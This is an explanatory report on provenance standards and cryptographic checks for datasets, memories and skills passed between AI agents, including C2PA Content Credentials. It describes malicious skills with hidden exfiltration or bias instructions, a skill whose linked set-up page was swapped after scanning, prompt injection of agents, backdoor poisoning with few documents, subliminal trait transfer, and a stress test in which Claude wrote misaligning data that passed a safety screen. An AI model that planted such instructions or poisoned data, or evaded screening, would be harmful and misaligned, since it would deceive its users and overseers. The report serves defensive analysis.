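# Provenance standards for knowledge exchanged between autonomous AI agents

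## What is provenance, and what does a receiving agent need to know?

Provenance is a record of where an item came from and what happened to it on the way. Museums keep such records for paintings, archives keep them for papers, and computer scientists have built equivalents for data and software. Provenance is now useful for AI agents too, because they increasingly work with material produced by other agents or by publishers they know nothing about.

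An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting with limited supervision. For example, an agent might read a company's invoices, look up the orders behind them and prepare the payments. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an agent more generally as something that acts on its environment to reach goals, given its beliefs about that environment. People learn most of what they know from others, since nobody has time to master every subject. Marchal and colleagues argue that the grounds for trusting what others say matter even more when people rely on agents that in turn rely on other agents.

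Much of what agents pass to one another consists of datasets, memories and skills. A dataset is a collection of records, such as a table of prices. Memories are notes that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task.

An agent can receive these items in several ways. It may fetch a dataset through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. It may receive a note over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. Or it may download a skill from a registry, a site where publishers share files. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes companies in finance, health care and IT whose agents already use such protocols and act across organisational boundaries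 without continuous human supervision. It rates both MCP and A2A as only partial answers to identifying an agent, and notes that MCP leaves identity out of scope by design. A message sent over a standard protocol may therefore include very little information about who is responsible for it.

### A purchasing agent and three deliveries

Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that compares suppliers, places orders and prepares payments. A sourcing firm that negotiates with the same suppliers for several clients also runs an agent. The sourcing firm's agent sends the purchasing agent a dataset of current supplier prices, a memory note that one supplier's bank account has changed, and a skill for reconciling invoices (matching each one to its order and delivery).

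Each of these could do a different kind of damage. A wrong price costs the manufacturer a little on every order until someone notices. A false account number sends a whole payment to a thief, and the manufacturer may never get it back. The harm from a bad skill is harder to bound because the skill includes a script that runs with whatever access the purchasing agent has. The recipient, meaning the purchasing agent and the software around it, must decide whether to use each item and for what.

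### Four questions that "verified" runs together

People often ask whether an item is "verified", which can refer to at least four separate properties: its integrity (whether it is unchanged since some stated moment), its origin (who issued it), its lineage (what earlier items it was made from), and whether it is true or, in the case of a skill, safe to run.

The note about the bank account shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a fraudster posing as the supplier emails new account details to the sourcing firm. The firm's agent stores them in a note and later sends it on. Nobody alters the note, so its integrity is intact. It does come from the sourcing firm's agent, which correctly records that the information came from an email. The note is still false, and the manufacturer's next payment goes to the fraudster.

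Cryptography can establish an item's integrity and, if the right people hold the keys, its origin. For lineage, it can protect someone's claim about what went into the item from undetected changes, but it cannot check that the claim was right to begin with. Nor can it show that the item is true or safe. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, acknowledges the limit on truth in its own format for signed digital credentials. Its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". W3C defines verification more narrowly, as a check that a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer.

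### What each cryptographic tool proves

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any practical length into 256 bits. Changing one digit of the account number in the note flips roughly half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a recipient that recomputes the hash and gets the expected value can assume the file is the same. The hash does not prove who made the file. An attacker who can replace both the price dataset and the hash published beside it will pass the check, so the expected hash has to reach the recipient by a route the attacker does not control.

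A digital signature removes the need for a separate route for every file. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that hash. One widely used family of schemes uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that a program can add together. The private key is a number *d* and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a publicly known starting point. Computing *Q* from *d* is fast, but recovering *d* from *Q* on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps by the best published method, far more than any existing computer can perform. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but it does not prove that the signer was the key's rightful owner or had read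 the file.

A public key is only a number, though, and the purchasing agent needs to know whose it is. It can find out from a certificate, a signed statement in which an issuer, known as a certificate authority, declares that a given key belongs to a given name. The certificate does not prove that the named organisation is honest or competent.

Anyone can become an issuer, so each verifier needs a trust list, which is the set of signers or certificate issuers it will accept. In the example, the manufacturer's security staff would choose the list or, more likely, inherit one from a software vendor. An issuer's place on the list shows only that whoever keeps the list accepted it, not that the issuer does its job well.

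Keys leak and companies change owners, so an issuer also needs a way to revoke a key or certificate, which means withdrawing trust in it before it expires. One method in W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024) is to publish a string of bits that records the status of many credentials. Each credential has a position in the string, and the issuer revokes the credential by flipping the bit at that position. A key that has not been revoked may still be unsafe, because it may have been stolen without anyone noticing yet.

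A Merkle tree extends hashing from a single file to a large collection. A program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. Any change to an entry changes the root. To show that the price dataset is among a million entries, a prover needs only about twenty other hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes and 2^20 is roughly a million. Membership does not prove that an entry is accurate or that the collection is complete.

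A transparency log uses this structure to keep a public, append-only record of signatures in which outsiders can detect later tampering. The operator publishes a new signed root whenever the log grows, and anyone can check that the new tree contains the old one intact. Observers also need to compare the roots they have seen, because a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to the manufacturer and another to everybody else. A log entry does not prove that its signature was legitimate, because a thief who signs a malicious skill with a stolen key can log that signature like any other. But the key's owner can find the signature by checking the log.

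To check the bank-account note fully, the purchasing agent's software would hash the note, confirm that the signature matches the hash and the sourcing firm's public key, trace the certificate to an issuer on the trust list, check whether anyone has revoked the certificate, and look for the signature in a log. If every step succeeds, the manufacturer knows that someone signed this exact note with the sourcing firm's key, but not whether the supplier changed banks. Calling the supplier on a number the manufacturer already had would settle that better than all these steps together.

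### Doubts about the mathematics

Signatures are only as secure as the mathematics behind them, and in December 2026 part of that mathematics is in doubt. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Neither announcement named an algorithm.

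In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the list of algorithms the NSA wants system owners to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. These include P-256 and Ed25519, which are common choices for signing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, offers some support, reporting that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, with the caution that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

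If the inference is right, somebody with enough computing power could get from *Q* back to *d*, sign a false price list in the sourcing firm's name, and pass every step of the check. The remedy is to move to newer signature schemes such as ML-DSA, one of the US government's post-quantum standards. These standards rest on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings do not affect them. The move is slow because it is not enough for the sender to upgrade. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only once a verifier has no vulnerable anchors left, so a forger can use any weak key that remains on the manufacturer's trust list. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, found that the advisory puts as much emphasis on how easily an organisation can replace an algorithm as on how strong the algorithm is. The list that Valsorda quotes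 does not include hash functions, so on the public evidence a plain comparison of hashes still works.

### A vocabulary for lineage

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a shared vocabulary for recording lineage, built on three terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity, or for what another agent does. This meaning is much broader than "AI agent", since a PROV agent can be a person, a company or any running software.

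In these terms, the price dataset is an entity. It was generated by an activity, compiling prices, which used other entities, the suppliers' quotes. The sourcing firm's AI agent did the compiling on the firm's behalf, and both the AI agent and the firm are agents in PROV's sense. PROV has a named relation for each of these links, and the one for acting on another's behalf leaves part of the responsibility with the party that delegated the work. Recording the responsible parties is useful because, as W3C observes, readers may trust data from a respected independent organisation more than data from a lobby group. Knowing that the prices came from the suppliers and not from a competitor gives a recipient evidence about whether they are accurate, though not proof.

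The phrase "fixed aspects" is there because a thing's provenance is hard to state precisely when its contents keep changing, as with the data behind a daily weather report. Agent memory has the same problem. If the sourcing firm's agent edits its note about the supplier every week, each version is best treated as a separate entity with its own hash and history.

PROV also does not specify when one entity derives from another, as its editors openly state. A derivation links a new entity to an older one that influenced it, but the standard treats that link as "determined by unspecified means". In the editors' example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it, so the activity used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. The problem is worse with AI agents. An agent may open forty quotes and build its price table from twelve of them, and a list of the files it opened will not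 show which twelve.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, apply the PROV approach to the inner workings of agents and distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A record of the purchasing agent's run could therefore show accurately that the note led to the payment, without being evidence that the account number was right. They also ask how such records are produced and what protects them from later changes. Few of the 71 works in their survey report records that are signed or would reveal tampering. The collection is hand-picked and not exhaustive, but it suggests that anyone relying on lineage records inside agent systems must currently, in most cases, trust whoever runs the system.

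### Who might tamper, and where

Someone could interfere with an item at five points between its first draft and its arrival. In the table below, "build" means the step that turns an author's source files into the package that others download.

| Point | What could happen in the example | What the recipient's checks would show |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The skill's writer hides an instruction to copy invoices to an outside address | Nothing wrong: the signature is genuine |
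| Build | An intruder alters the script after the author has finished it and before packaging | Nothing wrong, if the build system then signs the altered package |
| Registry | An intruder swaps the stored skill, or a stranger uploads a lookalike under a similar name | The swap fails against the publisher's signature; the lookalike carries a valid signature of its own |
| Transit | Someone changes the account number on the way | The signature no longer fits |
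| Sending agent | A fraudulent email leads the agent to write a false note | Nothing wrong: the agent signs its own mistake |

Hashes and signatures are most useful against tampering in transit and file swaps in a registry. They are least useful at the two ends of the chain, because a malicious author or an agent misled by an attacker can still produce a valid signature.

The sending agent deserves the most suspicion of the five, partly because it can introduce errors without bad intentions. It may drop a caveat when it shortens a note, or merge two suppliers with similar names. It is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads and the agent follows them. Its credentials remain valid in all these cases. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity, a kind of credential that a platform issues to a running program, "authenticates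 the container and not the content". The manufacturer can be quite sure that it is talking to the sourcing firm's agent without knowing what that agent has read.

This threat model assumes that the manufacturer's trust list is the one its staff chose and that the checking software is intact. An attacker who controlled that software could make any check succeed.

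## Why not simply inspect what another agent sends?

A valid signature does not show that an item is safe, so the manufacturer might prefer to ignore the source and examine the item itself. Its software would run every skill through a scanner and every dataset through a filter, and the purchasing agent would use whatever passed. This approach needs no trust list, works on items from strangers, and can catch an honest sender's mistakes. With a good enough scanner, provenance would matter much less.

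A skill scanner looks for signs that a skill will steal data, run an attacker's program or make the agent act against its user. Some scanners apply fixed rules to the skill's text and code. Others use a language model to check whether the skill's instructions fit its stated purpose. Several combine both methods.

### Malicious skills in public registries

Much of the evidence concerns ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The most widely repeated count, 341 malicious skills out of 2,857, comes from the security company Koi (2026), which audited every skill then on the site. All but six of the 341 apparently belonged to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and similar utilities. Their documentation listed another program for the user to install first, and that program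 stole passwords and other credentials. On 16 February 2026 Koi updated its count to 824 among more than 10,700 skills, or about 8%, down from 12% in the original audit.

Estimates of how common such skills are vary widely. The security company ESET flagged just over 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills as malicious, about one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, puts the figure at 6,637 out of 35,878, nearly one in five. Part of the gap comes from the samples, because VirusTotal counted skills submitted to it rather than a cross-section of any registry. Koi, ESET and VirusTotal all sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the danger.

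Even careful reviewers disagree about what counts as malicious. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, looking for evidence that each skill's author meant to compromise the user. They agreed that 95 were malicious, but judged 34 benign and the rest risky or ambiguous. All the counts above are therefore rough.

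VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code. The harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language. One skill for writing sales emails told the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Another, for looking up health statistics, told it to report zero malaria in Nigeria whatever the data showed. A person who read the file could usually see the instruction, although its author might have worded it to look routine. VirusTotal found only 90 skills, 1.4% of the malicious ones, that hid the instruction from a human reader.

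### A skill that changed after the scan

In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed that a scanner can examine a skill correctly and still miss the attack. AIR published a skill advertised as a way to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill contained an instruction to follow the set-up steps at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the address at first led to the genuine documentation, and that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script was deliberately harmless and only sent AIR the user's email address.

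AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody else has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The method is better documented than the scale. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill through its public GitHub history, found the file still available in September, and points out that the file contains no malicious line. It told agents to consult the latest documentation and install what they needed, as an honest author would for a new tool, but it gave the wrong address. According to AIR figures reported by SiliconANGLE, more than 17,800 public add-ons with 6.7 million installations took instructions from unverified outside sources.

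Scanners also miss harmful software in the package itself. In November 2026, AIR reported fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills that installed a password-stealing program. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), AIR found the malicious files in 487 public code repositories, and one of the skills was still available in a registry that displayed three passed security audits beside it.

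### How accurate are the scanners?

Controlled tests give more favourable results and show that scanning unknown skills before installing them provides substantial protection. Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a security review. Running on Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the benign ones. Scanners that used a language model generally did better than those with fixed rules alone, largely because rules often miss attacks written in plain language.

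Other researchers have tested scanners on different collections of skills, with much less consistent results. The table below adds figures from *MalSkillBench* (2026), *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), *SkillGate* (2026), and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026). The last two papers test their own scanners, SkillGate and SkillFortify.

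| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco, with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Cisco, default output | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco, local analysis | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| ClawHub's own rules | Yang and colleagues | 7.4% | 0% |
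| Sentry | *MalSkillBench* | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| SkillGate | *SkillGate* | 76.9% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 25.3% | 49.9% |

Different settings explain some of the spread in the Cisco rows, but the choice of test skills also matters a great deal. SkillFortify's developers generated their benign examples to contain no malicious behaviour, and they acknowledge that real skills would be a harder test. *MaliciousSkillBench* ran a harder test, using skills from sources it had kept apart from its training data, and SkillFortify flagged about half of the benign skills while missing three-quarters of the malicious ones. Yang and colleagues saw a similar drop on a collection they had not used before, where their best performer, skill-vetter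 with Qwen3.6, missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills. For a recipient, checking skills from unknown publishers is much like scanning an unfamiliar collection.

False alarms become a serious problem when malicious skills are rare. Suppose one skill in 300 is malicious, as in ESET's count, and a company scans 10,000 of them with a tool that performs as well as skill-vetter did in the main test. The tool would catch about 31 of the 33 malicious skills but also block about 630 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twenty would be right. On ClawHub, NVIDIA's skillspector advises against installing 45.8% of the roughly 84,600 skills for which Yang and colleagues collected its results. Unless malicious skills are far more common than in any of the counts above, most of those warnings are wrong, and users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

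Running several scanners together does not solve this. *MalTool* (2026) tried it on software tools for agents, and the combined scanners often flagged more than half of the benign ones. Two of its authors inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious.

A scanner's verdict isn't always stable either. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based scanner three times on the same skills. In their hardest collection, taken from public registries, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict between runs on 64.3% of the skills, and even the most consistent scanner did so on 16.3%. An attacker can also revise a skill after each rejection, so the scanner has to catch every version.

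Many of the errors come more from misinterpreting suspicious behaviour than from failing to recognise it. More than a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to credentials or local files. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to an outside server, but that server belonged to the company that had issued the key. Scanners make the opposite error just as often. In 64% to 90% of the misses by model-based scanners, depending on the scanner, the scanner had noticed the malicious content but rated it too mildly or dismissed it on review. One spotted instructions to bias company valuations and let them through as a compliance matter outside its scope. A manufacturer could lose a lot of money if its agent used a similarly biased skill to compare suppliers.

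### Datasets that look clean

Datasets are easier to inspect in some respects. Software can check the sourcing firm's price list for missing values, duplicate rows and implausible jumps, and compare a sample with quotes from elsewhere. But agents and their operators also use datasets to fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of examples. Inspecting individual records may not reveal whether such a dataset is harmful, because the harm comes from training on all of them together.

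Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an extreme case in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. After discarding every answer that did not follow a strict numerical format, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards.

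The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers to all kinds of questions after training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on ordinary teachers' numbers. Language models could not reliably find the hidden trait in the data when asked to look for it.

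The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, and some mathematics suggests why. Suppose both start with the same parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and some training moves the teacher to θ + εδ, where δ is the direction of the change and ε is small. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about ε*J*δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small step to reduce half the squared difference, it moves by ηε*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the step size. The inner product of this move with δ is ηε‖*J*δ‖², which is never negative. To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, cannot move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and usually moves it the same way. The argument covers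 only one small step, but the experiments indicate that the effect often persists over a whole training run. It also relies on the shared starting point, without which the difference between the two outputs is no longer about ε*J*δ.

Deliberate poisoning is a different danger, and it takes little material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish in response to the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text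 as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their proportion when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough for a larger model or a subtler behaviour. The experiment also tested how many poisoned documents were needed, not whether they could get past a filter, and documents full of gibberish are easy to spot. Still, the results change how much a filter has to catch. If poison had to make up a constant share of the dataset, an attacker would need more documents as datasets grew. But if the number needed stays roughly constant, a filter that removed nine in ten poisoned documents would only raise the number an attacker must supply from 250 to 2,500.

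In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) told Claude, the company's model, to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing safety screening. In this stress test, Claude could practise against the screen and see how it was doing, and it succeeded given enough attempts. An outsider with no access to the screen would find this harder, but an agent that can probe a recipient's filter repeatedly might have much the same advantage as Claude did.

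Adding good data to bad does not necessarily dilute the harm either. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect of its own can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data, possibly because the contrast teaches the model when to show the poisoned behaviour and when not to. A recipient could therefore test a suspect dataset, find almost no effect, and then create the backdoor by mixing in harmless data. Inspecting either dataset alone would not rule this out.

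### Which of these gaps could provenance fill?

Provenance would help most where the content looks the same whether or not it is dangerous. With subliminal learning, a record of which model generated the data would be the useful warning. A recipient that knew the price data came from a model built on the same base as its own could decline to train on it, or could use it to train a model from a different family. If someone later discovered that the teacher was misaligned, the recipient could also use the record to find out which of its models had learned from it.

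Lineage would also make poisoning easier to contain. If each document carries a reliable record of its contributor, a recipient that finds one poisoned document can remove everything else from the same source. It can also limit how much it accepts from any one unknown contributor. Souly and colleagues' result implies that this limit should be a number of documents rather than a percentage, since 0.1% of a large dataset could be far more than 250 documents. But an attacker could open many accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the registry checks who is behind them.

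For AIR's skill, a signature or hash on the skill file alone would not have helped, because that file never changed. The publisher would also have had to list a hash for every outside page the skill relied on, and the agent would have had to reject any page that no longer matched. An agent could also have avoided the trap by checking whether the set-up page belonged to Google. Knowing who controls a server would also resolve some false alarms, including the one about the phone-call skill.

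Copies are a simpler case. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports the security firm Zenity's finding that attackers cloned existing skills and added malicious code later. A publisher's signature would distinguish the original from the clone if the recipient knew which publisher it wanted. If the recipient had also pinned the exact version it had reviewed, it would not have received the code added later.

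Provenance does little to protect against a stranger who signs a malicious skill under a new name. A scanner would also miss the note about the supplier's bank account, because it would find only a plausible company name and a valid account number. Provenance can even mislead. In the campaign that AIR reported in November, the attacker used a stolen access token to add the malicious files to 20 repositories belonging to real developers. Anyone who judged those files by their source account would have had good reason to trust them, and only inspecting the files had a chance of revealing the problem.

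## Can C2PA Content Credentials vouch for text, datasets and models?

A signature on the price dataset would be more useful to the manufacturer if it came with a history that any company's software could read. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a standard for such histories, called Content Credentials. The group designed it for photographs, video, audio and documents, to show where they came from and whether AI was involved in making them. C2PA has since written guidance for datasets and AI models, and in 2026 it added ways to attach a history to plain text. The standard therefore covers most of what agents exchange, at least in principle.

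### How a manifest works

The basic unit is the manifest, a signed bundle of statements about one item. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) describes how software builds it. The software first creates assertions, which are single statements about the item, such as when someone created it, which tool they used or what they edited. One assertion contains a hash of the item itself. The software then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with the signer's private key. The manifest consists of the assertions, the claim and the signature.

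One signature protects everything because the hashes are nested. An assertion contains a hash of the price dataset, the claim contains a hash of that assertion, and the signature covers the claim. If a fraudster changes a price, the dataset no longer matches the hash in the assertion. The fraudster can update that hash, but then the assertion no longer matches the hash in the claim, and updating the claim makes the signature fail.

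C2PA calls a hash used in this way a hard binding. The hash stops matching as soon as a website shrinks a photograph, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a screenshot can lose the manifest entirely. C2PA therefore also allows soft bindings, which are either invisible watermarks in the content or fingerprints, sets of features that stay much the same after small changes. Software can use a soft binding to find the lost manifest in an online repository. Because soft bindings tolerate changes, they cannot show that an item is intact. They also suit pictures better than tables of numbers, which have little room for a watermark that doesn't corrupt the data.

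A validator, the software that checks a manifest, starts by finding the most recent one. It checks the signature, the timestamp, any revocation information, the assertions and the records of earlier material, and compares the file with its hash. It also looks for the issuer of the signer's certificate on a trust list. C2PA keeps one list for signers and another for timestamp authorities, which are services that sign a statement of when they received a signature. A manifest can be intact and reported as "valid" even if the issuer is not on a trust list, so an agent needs to read both results.

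The signer is often a product rather than a person or company. According to C2PA's explainer, the signing key belongs to the software or hardware that did the work, and the core standard does not cover the identity of people or organisations, though extensions can add it. Without such an extension, a manifest on the price dataset might prove which spreadsheet program wrote the file, but the manufacturer wants to know which firm produced it. The sourcing firm would need an identity extension or a certificate in its own name, and the manufacturer's software would have to accept the issuer.

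### Ingredients, and why a recipient usually can't recheck them

C2PA records lineage by listing an item's ingredients, the earlier items that went into it. A new item's manifest can include the manifests of all its ingredients, which in turn include the manifests of their own ingredients.

Suppose a supplier sends the sourcing firm a signed quote, and the firm's agent uses it in the price dataset. The dataset's manifest will include the quote's manifest, which contains the quote's hash, but usually not the quote itself, so the purchasing agent can't check the hash. C2PA therefore has the software validate each ingredient when adding it and store the result in the new manifest.

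The purchasing agent therefore receives the sourcing firm's word that the quote was valid at the time. The firm's signature protects that statement from later changes. But if the firm's software had a bug, or an attacker controlled it, the stored result could be false and the manifest would look the same. With small text files like these quotes, the firm can easily send them along or keep them at a stable address so that the recipient can hash them itself. Hours of raw video would be harder to send.

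The tree can also have gaps. If someone edits a file in a program that does not support C2PA and then opens it in one that does, the next signer implicitly vouches for the unrecorded edit, according to the explainer. An agent that routinely edits and re-signs files could therefore vouch for many changes it has never examined. Signers may also remove assertions, for instance to protect a source, as long as the manifest declares the removal.

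### Datasets and models

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies these parts to data. A dataset in a single file needs one manifest with one hash. Most training data comes in text or binary formats that, according to the guidance, cannot hold a manifest, so the manifest goes into a separate "sidecar" file that links to the dataset. For a dataset spread over many files, a collection hash lists the address and hash of each file, and the signature covers the list. The guidance recommends covering the training, test and evaluation sets separately, because an attacker can harm a model by moving examples between them or changing the order of the examples.

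Collection hashes would suit the sourcing firm. If it kept one file per supplier, the purchasing agent could fetch and check only the files for the three suppliers it was comparing.

C2PA's guidance treats the base model and the tuning dataset as ingredients of a fine-tuned model. The same applies to LoRA adapters, small add-on networks that work only with the base model they came from. Such a record would show when models share a base, which subliminal learning usually depends on. A model's output can also have a manifest, which labels it as non-media data produced by a trained model and can list the model and the prompt as ingredients. The sourcing firm's agent could use this to mark its price table as machine-made and list the quotes it is based on. C2PA has no guidance yet for combinations of several models, which are common in agent systems.

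The guidance overstates how well a hash protects against poisoning. It presents the hash as a way to verify that a poisoning attack has not modified a dataset, but a hash cannot reveal poisoned data that was already there at signing. One sample record also lists SHA-1 as its hash function, although researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

### Attaching a manifest to text

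Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added support for plain text in January 2026, and version 2.4 followed in April. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers three methods in version 2.4. Encypher wrote C2PA's text specification and sells signing services built on it.

A web page can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in its header. For source code, configuration files and Markdown, the software adds a visible block with a begin line and an end line, either in a comment or in the front matter (the settings at the top of the file). This suits skills well because their instructions are usually in Markdown with front matter.

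The remaining method is for plain text with nowhere else to put a manifest. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. Each normally follows another character and selects a particular form of it, such as the emoji version of a double exclamation mark. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can encode a manifest as one variation selector per byte and add the result to the end of the text. A manifest of 10,000 bytes becomes 10,000 invisible characters, which take up as much as 40,000 bytes in the usual UTF-8 encoding.

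### Would the invisible characters reach the recipient?

The invisible characters that carry a text's manifest are meant to survive copying and pasting, but an agent pipeline does much more to a text than copy and paste it. The biggest threat to the manifest is probably the recipient's own security software. Invisible characters can hide instructions from a person while a language model still reads them, so a careful recipient has good reason to strip them out. A price list would then still be readable but would have no manifest. To keep a record of its provenance, the software would have to validate the manifest and store the result outside the text before stripping the characters. That still wouldn't help if an email gateway or another company's agent had already removed them.

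The people who maintain Unicode are also unhappy with the method. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) noted that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks their rules, and suggested that the European Union's requirement to mark AI-generated text might explain the hurry. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record a long discussion of fragility, security and conformance. The committee then recommended formal liaison with C2PA.

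Two months later, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software should display misplaced selectors with the symbol for a missing character, often an empty box, citing spoofing and prompt injection. Under that rule, the signed price list would end in thousands of boxes. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* revised the wording on variation sequences and conformance, but this draft can still change.

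Ordinary handling also causes problems. If an agent pastes two signed notes into one text, Encypher's software reports an error, because it accepts only one manifest per text. A model that retypes a text instead of copying the file is very unlikely to reproduce thousands of invisible characters in the right order, and any paraphrase breaks the hash anyway. In a table, the characters would land in the last cell or in an extra row, where they could disrupt a program that needs a number there. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library for this method, has an optional checksum so that a damaged manifest causes an error instead of decoding to the wrong bytes.

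These are reasons to expect losses, but they don't show how often losses happen. Agents rarely need to take the risk, because those that can exchange files can send a sidecar instead. According to the library's documentation, the specification reserves the invisible method for cases where no other is feasible.

### Which edits break the hash?

Suppose the price dataset is a CSV file, a plain text table with commas between the columns. A sidecar manifest would hash the file's exact bytes. The invisible method converts the text to a standard Unicode form before hashing it, because a letter such as é can be encoded as a single character or as an e followed by an accent.

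| What happens to the dataset | Sidecar manifest | Invisible manifest |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster changes a price from 0.14 to 0.41 | Breaks | Breaks |
| An agent sorts the rows by price | Breaks | Breaks |
| A spreadsheet shortens 0.140 to 0.14 | Breaks | Breaks |
| A program switches to Windows line endings | Breaks | Breaks |
| A program changes how it encodes é | Breaks | Should still match |
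| An agent copies out the ten rows it needs | Breaks | Breaks |
| Someone compresses the file and unpacks it again | Matches | Matches |
| Someone renames the file | Matches, but software may lose the link to the manifest | Matches |
| A supplier gives a false price before signing | Matches | Matches |

Most changes that break the hash are harmless. A failed check shows only that some bytes differ, so an agent that treated every failure as an attack would raise many false alarms. It is better to check the file on arrival, keep that copy unchanged and work on a second copy. If the agent then passes on a sorted or shortened version, it can sign a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient, although the next recipient will still have the rechecking problem described above.

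### The University of Maryland analysis

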